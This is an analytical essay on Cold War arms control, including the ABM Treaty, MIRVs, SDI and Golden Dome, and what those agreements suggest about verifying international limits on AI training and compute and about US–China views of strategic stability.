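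MIRVs, which let one missile carry several separately aimed warheads, made a surprise attack more feasible, a danger the treaty was meant to reduce. An attacker would want to aim about two warheads at each missile silo, in case one failed. Destroying 1,000 silos would therefore take 2,000 missiles with one warhead each, but only 200 with ten. Kissinger's 1983 *Time* essay, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, also argued that a surprise attack with single-warhead missiles would have needed a vast numerical advantage. He regretted that negotiators had counted missiles and bombers just as the warheads on them were multiplying. By 1983, the Soviet Union's 308 largest missiles could carry enough warheads to aim nearly three at every American silo, although American submarines could still have retaliated.

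In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution, aimed chiefly at MIRVs, that urged both countries to suspend the deployment of strategic weapons. American briefing notes from May 1972 acknowledged that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs. But the Pentagon wanted to keep the warheads, and the administration accepted the risk because MIRVs were the main American advantage while the agreement lasted.

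In his winter 1985 *Foreign Affairs* essay "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?", Schelling called the ABM Treaty "not merely the high point but the end point of successful arms control". Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013) quotes the essay at length. Schelling complained that negotiators had stopped asking what kind of weapons each side had and started counting them. He thought nobody had given a convincing reason for preferring smaller numbers, apart from saving money. He wanted reliable retaliatory weapons "neither susceptible to preemption nor capable of preemption". According to Cameron, he was especially worried that the talks had neglected accuracy, speed of delivery, readiness, and the number of warheads available for each target.

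Schelling was too gloomy about what would follow. The INF Treaty came two years later, and large cuts in long-range weapons followed in the 1990s. Krepon, who wrote the commentary for Arms Control Wonk, also defends counting weapons, because other governments can use the numbers to judge whether the nuclear powers are keeping their promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But he agrees with Schelling on the central point, and thinks weapons able to destroy other weapons have done more than missile defences to keep large arsenals from shrinking.

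### A radar in Siberia and a laser in space

In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory, not outward from the border. Soviet officials said it was for tracking satellites. Members of the US Congress visited the site in 1987, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. In his CSBA paper, Edelman lists resolving such violations among the conditions for the agreements that ended the Cold War.

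The satellites had worked as the treaty's drafters hoped. One radar would not have given the Soviet Union a national defence, and the United States had time to object. But the commission could not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union denied the facts and the United States could only repeat its charge. The Soviet Union admitted the violation only after six years and a change of leadership.

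The other major dispute was over what the treaty's text meant. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a defence against nuclear missiles that would partly use lasers in space. The treaty seemed to forbid testing such a defence, since Article V banned space-based systems. In October 1985 the administration adopted what became known as the broad interpretation, which allowed it to develop and test space-based systems.

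The argument was about the word "currently" in the treaty's definition of an ABM system. Article II described a system for countering long-range missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On the traditional reading, "currently" meant that these were only examples, so the same bans applied to anything that did the same job in future. On the broad reading, the definition covered only the listed parts, and lasers fell under a separate statement the negotiators had agreed, which required discussions if either side created missile defences "based on other physical principles". The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* supported the broad reading, arguing that American statements made during ratification had been imprecise and that Moscow was violating the treaty anyway. The New York Review of Books called it self-serving.

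Reagan decided to keep the programme within the traditional reading for the time being but maintained that the broad reading was correct. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected the broad reading. Senator Sam Nunn studied the records of the ratification debate and concluded that the Senate had approved the stricter treaty, and Congress then refused to fund tests that would break it. This is some of the best evidence for Adler's view that ideas mattered, because people who believed in the treaty's purpose could still stop a popular president from reinterpreting it thirteen years after the signing.

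### The American exit and Golden Dome

The treaty's logic assumed two rivals. After North Korea tested a missile over Japan in August 1998, many Americans began to fear an attack from a small country that deterrence might not restrain. The Clinton administration tried and failed to persuade Russia to amend the treaty to allow a limited defence. On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the United States left on June 13, 2002, and broke ground a few days later on a test site in Alaska that the treaty had prohibited.

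Russia did not respond with an immediate arms race. In May 2002, knowing that the treaty was about to end, it signed an agreement with the United States to cut long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Edelman credits the fairly good relations of the time, which supports Bull's view that politics matters more than technology. The small size of the American system also helped. By 2017 it had 44 interceptors, too few to stop a Russian retaliation. But the day after the American withdrawal, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented the nuclear-powered Burevestnik missile and Poseidon torpedo as an answer to American missile defence.

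In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, which he later named Golden Dome. It is supposed to defend the whole country against missiles from Russia, China and smaller powers, and to include interceptors in space. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion and be ready before his term ended in January 2029. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that month that the space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years, for a system designed to stop one or two missiles fired by a small power. Russia and China condemned the plan as destabilizing. Articles I and V of the ABM Treaty would have forbidden it.

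The rival explanation fits this part of the history better than Adler's. The United States accepted the treaty when Congress was mostly unwilling to pay for a defence and few scientists thought one could work. Once enough officials believed that the technology had improved, the United States withdrew, as the treaty allowed on six months' notice. If governments agree to limit a technology because they doubt it works, they should expect the limit to come under pressure as the technology improves, and AI is improving much faster than interceptors did.

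### What an AI equivalent would need

Missile defence in 1972 had five features that made a treaty possible. Influential people on both sides thought a nationwide system would make war more likely or at least provoke a costly response. Satellites could see its largest parts. It was very expensive, and nobody had shown that it would work. It had no civilian use, so giving it up did not hurt either economy. The table compares two AI candidates for restraint against these features.

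| | Missile defence, 1972 | AI to find missile submarines and mobile launchers | Training runs aimed at superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do both sides think it destabilizing? | Enough officials did | The more exposed side does | Some officials and many scientists do |
| Can a rival see it? | Yes, the radars | The larger sensors, but not the software | The data centres, but not their purpose |
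| Is it costly? | Yes | Yes, for the sensors | Yes, but customers pay part |
| Do governments doubt it works? | Yes | Yes | Less than they did |
| Is it separate from civilian use? | Yes | Partly | No |

The use of AI that most resembles missile defence is locating a rival's retaliatory forces, because it too could make a first strike look survivable. Negotiators in 1972 concentrated on limiting radars, and the equivalent for AI would be to limit the equipment that supplies its data, as some participants in RAND's 2017 workshops suggested. A treaty could cap the number of long-endurance underwater drones, keep them and other listening devices out of agreed waters where missile submarines patrol, and prohibit tests in which a navy follows the other side's missile submarines. The last rule would copy the ABM Treaty's ban on testing anti-aircraft missiles in an ABM mode.

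A limit on tracking missile submarines would be harder to enforce than the ABM Treaty. Radar satellites that might detect a submarine's wake also watch ships, sea ice and oil spills. Navies use the same drones to hunt attack submarines that threaten their ships, and nobody expects them to stop. A country that already had these sensors could turn them against missile submarines by installing new software. In the earlier calculation, a cheat needed six years and its rival four. Here the cheat might need six months, and its rival might never notice. A limit would therefore have to keep the sensors few or far away, so that building up a dangerous number still took years.

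China would also have more reason to sign than the United States. American submarines are quieter than Chinese ones and the American navy is better at hunting submarines, so a ban would protect China's forces more. In the 1980s Soviet officials proposed zones where neither navy would hunt the other's missile submarines, and the United States, which had the advantage, was not interested. The 1972 bargain got around a similar imbalance by linking two different concerns. Moscow wanted to stop American defences, and Washington wanted to stop the growth in Soviet launchers. Today Washington is worried about China's nuclear arsenal, which the Pentagon expects to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. Trading limits on submarine tracking for a ceiling on Chinese warheads would link the two sides' concerns in the same way. China has never accepted such a ceiling, but it has never been offered this kind of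 trade either.

Training runs aimed at superintelligence meet fewer of the conditions. Anyone with satellite images can find a large data centre, but working out what it is doing is a separate problem. The same run that might produce a dangerous model also produces the one that a company sells. Giving up an interceptor saved the Soviet Union money without hurting its economy, while an AI company that gave up a training run would lose its next product. Doubt about whether the technology would work helped the ABM Treaty, but that doubt is disappearing for AI, as investors spend enormous sums in the belief that larger runs will work.

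A cap on computing power could fail to limit AI training much as SALT I failed to limit warheads. SALT I fixed the number of missile launchers, but MIRVs let each missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. A compute cap would likewise leave researchers free to find better methods. If these doubled what a given amount of computing could achieve every year, a cap set today would allow eight times as much in three years without anyone breaking it. The ABM Treaty's five-year reviews would come too late, so a compute cap would need a body with the power to lower it every few months. The treaty's Standing Consultative Commission could only discuss amendments, which both governments had to agree to.

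An AI treaty would also face the kind of dispute that arose over lasers. The word "currently" took thirteen years to cause serious legal trouble because missile defence changed slowly. A treaty that defined a dangerous AI system by its present parts, such as a certain kind of chip or training method, might be out of date before the US Senate voted on it. A definition based on what the system does would last longer, but inspectors would then have to determine what a model can do, which is much harder than photographing a radar.

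There is some hope for limits on submarine tracking because neither navy is known to have a large fleet of drones that can follow a submarine for weeks. The ABM Treaty was also agreed early. In 1972 the Soviet Union had one working missile defence site and the United States was still building its first, so neither had to dismantle much or overcome opposition from many people whose careers depended on a national defence. The bargain becomes much harder once a government has promised its voters a shield and begun paying contractors to build it, as with Golden Dome.

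## Can limits on AI be checked without exposing secrets?

American and Soviet satellites could check compliance with the ABM Treaty because large radars are visible from above, but a photograph cannot show what a computer program is learning. A government that wants to check a rival's AI will usually need access to the rival's buildings or computers, or permission to question its staff. Granting this can be dangerous because it may expose secrets, which may explain why rivals often fail to reach agreements that would benefit both.

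### The price of proving compliance

In 2016 governments spent about 2.2 percent of the world's output on their armed forces. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals don't agree to spend less while keeping the same military balance. They think the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat, is incomplete because a country can prove its honesty by allowing inspections. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing except whether a country was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A government that could see everything would detect cheating at once, and would then be no worse off than if it had never signed.

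Real inspectors also learn things unrelated to the agreement. An agreement therefore works only if inspectors are likely enough to catch cheating, and if what else they learn is not so useful that their own government would rather exploit it than keep the agreement. If the access needed to catch cheating reveals that much, the two sides cannot make a deal that both want.

The INF Treaty nearly failed because the inspections proposed to verify it would have exposed military secrets. The missiles it banned were small and travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could lose track of them. From 1980 to 1983 the United States asked to inspect any missile-related site at any time. Soviet officials thought the inspectors would study missiles that the treaty allowed. American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would see American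 radar, stealth technology and factory methods. In the next round, which began in 1985, the Americans asked for access to only one production plant and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

Invented figures show why the sensor helped. Suppose each side needed a 60 percent chance of catching a violation before it could rely on the treaty. Satellites alone might offer only 20 percent. Inspections anywhere might offer 95 percent but expose too much. The sensor might offer 70 percent and expose very little, so each side could accept it even though it missed three violations in ten. The American negotiators did accept that the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

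A country that blocks inspectors to protect itself can look guilty. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. He had reason to fear inspectors, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to get him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If Chinese officials kept Americans out of a data centre, they might also be hiding something other than a violation.

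Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together these cases account for almost 40 percent of all arms spending in the past two centuries, but the fear of inspectors did not necessarily cause all of that spending. In the INF case, Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds of talks, so the sensor was not the only change.

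### Why AI falls in the dead zone

Limits on some technologies are much harder to check without exposing secrets than limits on others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two variables. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else the inspectors would see.

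| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Satellites could check limits. | Warships and aircraft. Governments relied on spies or restricted inspections. |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear material. Governments accepted intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since about 1970. Almost every attempt at limits failed. |

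Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". They classified 24 weapons technologies and placed five there, at least for part of their history. Governments reached an agreement on only one of the five, biological weapons, and that agreement has serious verification problems. Five is a small sample, and governments may have had other reasons not to limit cyber weapons or drones.

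Satellites are stronger evidence because limits on them went from easy to hard to verify. In 1967 the United States accepted a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, since its intelligence agencies could tell a scientific satellite from a bomb. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans refused, but struggled to prove that it wasn't one. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

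Limits on AI are hard to check without exposing secrets. A model that schedules deliveries and one that schedules air raids may differ only in their data and instructions, so an inspector would need to look inside them. Weapons, banks and factories also use the same methods, so inspecting one system could reveal weaknesses in others. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can visit a power station without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In 2023 they suggested rules on how countries use AI instead of what they own. Such rules need no inspectors, but a government would discover a violation only after the damage was done.

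In their chapter of the 2025 RAND volume, Vaynman and Volpe look for a way to move weapons that use AI out of the dead zone. This has happened with missiles. In the early 1960s the superpowers launched military and civilian rockets from similar pads, but they later put their military missiles in underground silos to protect them, which also made them easy to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe want governments to deliberately make military AI easy to recognise, through the watermarks and separate hardware mentioned earlier, or by running military systems on isolated networks.

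They would give this job to a small cartel of leading states and companies that would set the standards and enforce them on one another. They doubt that the United States could impose standards alone, because its chip controls had not stopped Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from building competitive models. They also think a deal between two governments would leave out too many others with advanced AI, including companies. Companies might join to sell to governments at higher prices or to keep access to large markets, and governments could help pay for compliance.

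The cartel would make later limits on weapons easier to check, though it would not impose any itself, and its members would have less reason to hide what they were building. But a watermark identifies only the systems whose owners attach it. A government could hide a weapon by running it on ordinary commercial software, and finding it would take the kind of inspection that Vaynman and Volpe think governments will refuse. Armed forces would also have to give up some of the convenience of commercial models. In 2024 an American nuclear agency was already using Anthropic's Claude on a Top Secret network to assess risks.

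A limit on the size of training runs would apply to civilian and military AI alike, so checking it would not require knowing what a model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility from the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. That would have been much easier to check than a ban on tanks, but it would have deprived every economy of cars and lorries. Limiting the largest training runs would do less economic harm, because companies could still use and sell smaller models.

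### Accounting for the chips

Most technical work on verification takes this approach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Under its proposal, each country would declare what its large data centres are doing. Checks would then confirm that the declarations are true, that the models pass any agreed tests, that the known data centres are doing nothing else, and that there are no hidden ones. If every large group of chips is accounted for, a country has nowhere to run a large forbidden project.

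Inspectors could check a company's declaration about a training run by repeating small parts of the run. Suppose the company divides its record of the run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50 of them. If inspectors choose 60 segments at random and rerun them on a small group of computers that both governments trust, the chance that they miss every false segment is less than 5 percent. The computers could report only whether the results match, so no inspector would have to read the code.

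It is harder to show that the chips did nothing else. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 72 million hours of chip time in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of that time, the remaining 3.6 million hours are enough to keep 5,000 chips busy all month. Ten such data centres could hide the work of 50,000 chips.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work on its own. They expect governments to combine several, so that a cheater would have to get past all the ones they use.

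| Layer | How it would check | How ready it is | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep a protected record of their work | Some chips have basic versions; the rest needs research | Security flaws, or a chip supplier that one side distrusts |
| Taps on the network between chips | A device compares the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Tampering, or work disguised to match the declaration |
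| Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters | Inspectors compare the total work with what was declared | Needs research and trusted computers | Work hidden within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in private | Could start with little preparation | A small and loyal team |
| Interviews with staff | Interviewers look for inconsistent accounts | Could start with little preparation | Employees who lie well |
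| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal hidden projects | Exists already | Good secrecy, or evidence that other countries doubt |

The paper does not say when the first three would be ready. It reports a plausible answer to every technical problem it identifies, but predicts that cheats could get around the hardware until researchers make substantial progress. It also sets aside small projects, so all six layers might miss violations of a limit on a narrow military use of AI, which may need only a few chips.

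*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long some verification methods would take to build. It considers three tasks: finding out where AI chips are, showing that known chips are not part of a large training run, and confirming that a model under test is the one its owner actually uses. Inspectors could begin the first task now by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could instead report their rough location, which servers around the world would check by timing the chips' replies. Chips could still be smuggled past the cameras, or tampered with so that they report a false location.

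To rule out large training runs, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips. For example, each group of 128 chips would have fast internal links and slow links to everything else. The slow links would carry enough data to answer customers' questions but too little for many groups to train a model together efficiently. Inspectors would need to enter the building but would not need to see any code. Better ways of training over slow connections could weaken this limit. They might also let several sites with about 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres.

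Another of their devices would be a secure processor that attaches to an existing chip and could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They think researchers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. For the third task, a protected area on the chip would run only code that both sides had approved. Simple versions should be available soon, but today's chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government. Tests of what a model can do are also still unreliable.

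Most of their other methods need years of research. They remain hopeful because giving inspectors more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Coe and Vaynman's argument makes this less reassuring, because the methods available now are mostly those that expose the most, while the devices that would protect secrets have not been built.

Coe and Vaynman point out that a neutral inspector that revealed only whether a country was complying would avoid the problem, but both sides would have to trust it. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be neutral. Trusted computers would apply the same idea using machines. Chinese officials would have reason to suspect a back door in American chips, and American officials would worry about Chinese chips.

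### How growing compute shortens a pause

Even if governments solve these problems and agree to pause the development of more powerful AI, inspectors' job would still get harder every month. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computers. The country that is behind stays just as far behind, but a secret programme it started in the second year would have many more chips than one started on the first day, so it would catch up faster.

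Gan assumes that the follower begins six months behind and that computing power doubles every six months. The follower improves through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which at first account for 81 percent of its progress. There is less to pick up as the gap closes, so a follower that starts cheating on the first day of a pause needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If it starts cheating a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and if it starts two years in, it needs 5.7.

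The next step in the model is to determine whether inspections could deter cheating at a price both countries would pay. In Gan's example, each government values a successful pause at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2, an open race at 1, and waiting while the other advances at 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and an open race follows. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught reaches about 32 percent, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as a successful pause. With less time, inspectors must do more intensive and expensive work to reach 32 percent.

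| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for inspections | Better than racing, worth 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

In Gan's model, inspections would cost more than either country gains from the pause after 18.9 months. By comparison, Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has the two countries pausing for five years. Gan chose the model's values to illustrate the mechanism, and the time limit is sensitive to them. If inspections cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, but if they cost twice as much, it could not begin. If both countries also agreed to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors could confirm it, the limit would move from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

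Several of Gan's assumptions make the pause look easier than it would be. In Gan's main example, the leader responds to a warning at once. If restarting took two months, the limit would fall to 10.9 months, and by the same formula a delay of just over five months would rule out the pause. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that Washington is usually slow to act on violations, as it was with Russia and the INF Treaty. Gan also counts the money spent on inspections but not the secrets they might expose.

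The 32 percent chance of detection is meant to deter cheating, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To cut its chance of success to 10 percent, the countries would need more than three times as much inspection as either would accept.

Close rivals would find an agreement especially hard. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's basic price for inspections no pause could begin. China's best downloadable model is only about three months behind, although American controls limit China's supply of advanced chips. By this reasoning, the chip controls help the leader by giving it longer to respond. But in the main example, the follower always has 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. When Gan lets that time shrink as the leader's compute grows, the limit can fall from 18.9 to 12.4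 months. A larger American advantage would probably lower it further, which gives China a good reason to distrust such a pause.

Fear of AI can also weaken the agreement. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race at full speed has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader who believed that would not restart the race even after catching the other side cheating, so threatening to restart it would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause would gradually make a race less deadly and the threat more believable. With these risks, the pause would be worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

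### Which limits governments could check

The breakout argument is that a country could cheat and win before its rival notices and responds. Inspections help the rival notice sooner, but as compute grows, a cheater needs less time. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of limit.

| Limit | Can governments check it now? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The number of chips in declared data centres | Yes, if inspectors can go inside | Chips that nobody declared |
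| No very large training run in those data centres | Partly | Methods that protect secrets are unfinished |
| No very large training run anywhere | Not with confidence | Hidden chips, and runs spread over many sites |
| Safety tests before a model's release | Partly | Weak tests, and chips that a government might tamper with |
| No use of better training methods | No | Ideas need no factory and are easy to hide |
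| No military use of ordinary models | No | A few chips may be enough |

Breakout looks hardest in a very large training run, which needs thousands of chips for months and many employees, any of whom might talk. Few companies can make advanced chips, so governments could track new ones from the factory. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find, and China also makes its own. The last two limits in the table do little to answer the breakout argument. Better training methods would also weaken any cap on computing power, much as putting multiple warheads on each missile weakened SALT I's limit on launchers.

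The value of a successful secret advance matters as much as the quality of the inspections. In Gan's example, that value is 3.2. Aschenbrenner thought such an advance might allow a country to defeat a nuclear-armed rival, which could make it worth far more. If it were worth 10 and the other values stayed the same, inspectors would need an 83 percent chance of catching a cheat, and no pause could begin. A government that expects a smaller gain could accept weaker inspections. The next stage of AI might therefore be easier to limit than superintelligence, although the wish for a limit is strongest for superintelligence.

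Governments could begin some of this work without an agreement. Scher and Thiergart think researchers could develop one of the new chip devices in less than two years, but most of the other methods need years of research. The pause in Gan's main example lasts less than 19 months. If Washington and Beijing built the devices only after agreeing on a pause, they would at first have to rely on inspectors walking through each other's data centres.

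## What the United States and China mean by strategic stability

Even a limit that inspectors could check would be fragile if the United States and China disagreed about its purpose. Since May 2026 both governments have said they want a relationship of "strategic stability". In American theory the phrase covers crisis stability and arms race stability. Chinese officials usually mean something much broader, which can include trade, technology and Taiwan.

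### Two Chinese schools

In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, the arms control scholar Li Bin sorts Chinese experts into two schools. Li joined China's delegation to the test ban negotiations in 1996, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, and later wrote a book on arms control theory.

Li calls the first school holistic. Its members use strategic stability to mean the steadiness of the whole relationship between two countries, and treat nuclear weapons as one influence among many. Li's example is Men Honghua, a professor at Tongji University. The reductionist school, to which Li belongs, uses the phrase much as the Cambridge strategists did, for a situation in which neither country has much incentive to launch a nuclear attack or to race for more weapons. Some military scholars, such as Lu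 Yin, share this view.

Suppose the United States sold Taiwan many weapons while American and Chinese missile submarines stayed safely hidden. A reductionist could still call the nuclear relationship stable, but a holist would say stability had suffered. If the United States instead deployed hundreds of new missile interceptors during a year of friendly summits and growing trade, the reductionist would be more alarmed than the holist.

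Li admits that his own school has less academic influence than the holistic view, which is widespread among Chinese scholars of international relations and people who conduct foreign policy. He thinks this may be why nuclear talks with Chinese experts often include general topics. American specialists can therefore agree with Li's colleagues about missiles and still not know what Chinese diplomats would accept.

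Chinese experts have not always insisted on the broad meaning. According to Pacific Forum (2022), several of them told an American audience around the autumn of 2019 that both countries should insulate the nuclear relationship from their growing rivalry, and some of the Americans agreed. A dialogue report from Pacific Forum (2019) describes Chinese participants growing more comfortable with "strategic stability" as a principle for nuclear relations, just as the American side was signalling that it might drop the term.

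The word "deterrence" can also cause misunderstanding. According to a Carnegie Endowment brief on Chinese nuclear thinking, Chinese analysts usually see no difference between deterrence (using threats to stop someone from acting) and compellence (using threats to make someone act). When an American says that a missile is only for deterrence, these analysts may take this to mean that it is a tool of coercion.

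### The quarrel over mutual vulnerability

Chinese leaders decided to build nuclear weapons in the 1950s largely because American nuclear weapons threatened China, and they wanted a limited ability to retaliate. After China acquired long-range weapons in the 1980s, it kept so few that an attack might have destroyed them all. It relied for protection on keeping the number secret, which Li calls "quantitative ambiguity". As a hypothetical example, suppose American planners had found 20 Chinese missiles and were sure they could destroy them all. If they also thought there was a 25 percent chance that five more were hidden, an attack would carry a 25 percent risk of losing American cities. If China had only 20, publishing that number would have removed the risk.

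As American detection improved, secrecy was no longer enough, so China added missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles. Li objects that the United States then worked on ways to find those too, by tracking submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific and developing satellites to watch mobile missiles. American missile defence alarms Chinese experts most, because China's arsenal is so small that even a modest number of interceptors might stop every missile that survived a first strike.

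For years, Li writes, Washington's only answer was that its system was defensive and not directed at China. After the announcement of Golden Dome, the planned nationwide missile shield, Guo Xiaobing, a researcher in Beijing, noted that the United States had for the first time publicly directed such a system at rivals of its own size. Li says that from a Chinese perspective, the United States was openly abandoning strategic stability.

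American officials and experts disagree about China's nuclear deterrent. Some regard China's ability to retaliate as "a fact of life" that no policy can change. Others think the United States cannot accept being vulnerable to China and should use damage limitation to reduce the harm China could do. They worry that Chinese leaders who felt safe from American nuclear weapons would be more willing to use conventional forces, for instance against Taiwan. Specialists call this the stability–instability paradox.

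Perkovich, who defended the theory of mutual vulnerability against Green, has also argued that the United States should acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China. He argues that each government will be able to keep the other's society vulnerable for the foreseeable future, whatever either of them says. If he is right, refusing to acknowledge this does not protect American cities, and it gives Chinese planners a reason to think that Washington still hopes to escape retaliation and therefore to build more nuclear weapons.

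In March 2024, Liu Chong of CICIR, a Beijing research institute, attended the first face-to-face unofficial nuclear talks between Americans and Chinese since the pandemic. According to Yuan's summary, *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, Liu thought the Americans did not accept that mutual vulnerability requires both countries to have a second-strike capability. In his account, they believed that stability depended on leaving the existing balance of power unchanged. An unchanged balance would have suited Washington much better, since the United States had about 3,700 warheads in 2025 and China had about 600.

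The American definition of strategic stability partly supports each side. A Chinese force that can survive an attack makes a first strike less tempting, which improves crisis stability. But the growth of that force also gives the United States a reason to build more weapons, which weakens arms race stability. Li emphasises the first effect and suggests that Americans worry about Chinese growth mainly because they are used to superiority. His argument is strong for an arsenal of a few dozen missiles, but it weakens with every warhead beyond the number needed for retaliation, a number the Chinese government has not stated.

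### How the nuclear talks broke down

American organisers of nuclear dialogues often complain that their Chinese counterparts are not active enough. Li replies that China has more reason to complain. In the early 1990s China let American nuclear scientists visit its weapons laboratory and its test site. The United States had indicated it would receive Chinese scientists at its Nevada test site in return, but then refused.

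In the mid-1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories began an official exchange programme. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American nuclear weapon designs. The exchange stopped, and Chinese nuclear scientists found it harder to get American visas. Scientists from both countries tried to revive the exchange under Presidents Bush and Obama. According to Li, they failed because the American side would not acknowledge that the earlier exchanges had benefited both countries.

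The report outraged Chinese scholars, who saw it as an attack on the relationship. Americans who believed it had reason to see visits between weapons laboratories as an opening for spies. Coe and Vaynman's theory of inspections applies here too, since contact that reassures a rival can also expose secrets.

Another series of meetings ran in Monterey, California, from 1998 to 2016. After George W. Bush took office in 2001, his administration asked the organisers to remove strategic stability from the agenda, leaving topics such as non-proliferation. In September 2018 the United States imposed sanctions, including visa bans, on the Chinese military's Equipment Development Department because it had bought Russian weapons. Li says the department was also an important source of expertise for the nuclear dialogues.

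The main American complaint is that China will not discuss its growing nuclear arsenal. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), written the day before the leaders met in May, reported that American negotiators wanted to raise the subject but that China had already refused. It also reported that the United States had accused China earlier that year of carrying out secret nuclear tests. China denied this, and the organisation that monitors the test ban could not substantiate it.

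The Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* attributes the refusal to Beijing's belief that American hostility is to blame for the rivalry and that more nuclear weapons will steady the relationship, and to its suspicion that talk of limits is meant to lure it into restricting itself. China's old reliance on secrecy probably contributes too, although publishing a total would do less harm to a country with hundreds of warheads than it would have done to one with 20 missiles.

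Americans also object that China breaks off talks to protest over unrelated disputes. The two governments held official arms control talks in November 2023, their first in almost five years. China suspended them in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan. Rust (2026), in *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*, describes the underlying dispute. Washington wants guardrails that keep working whatever else happens between the two countries. Beijing would rather prevent crises than manage them, and it complains that the United States calls for guardrails and then provokes a confrontation.

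American opponents of mutual vulnerability fear that China would act more boldly over Taiwan if it felt safe from nuclear attack. Chinese officials seem to fear that reliable arrangements for managing crises would make the United States bolder there. Each government therefore holds back something that would make the other feel safer, which is close to the stability–instability paradox in reverse.

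### The formula of 2026

On May 14, 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Xi proposed "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". He gave it four parts: cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences, and peace that people can expect. Hong (2026) notes in *Xi-Trump summit* that the formula was meant to guide relations for "the next three years and beyond", which covers the rest of Trump's term. Rust observes that Xi moved some way towards the American view by accepting competition. In 2023, Xi had told the US secretary of state that great-power competition did not suit the times.

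China's idea of strategic stability included Taiwan from the start. Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Trump in Beijing* (2026) reports that Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries. If they handled it properly, he said, the relationship would "enjoy overall stability", and if not, they would have "clashes and even conflicts". Foreign Minister Wang Yi then linked stability to respect for China's "core interests" and to the joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, which deal with Taiwan's status.

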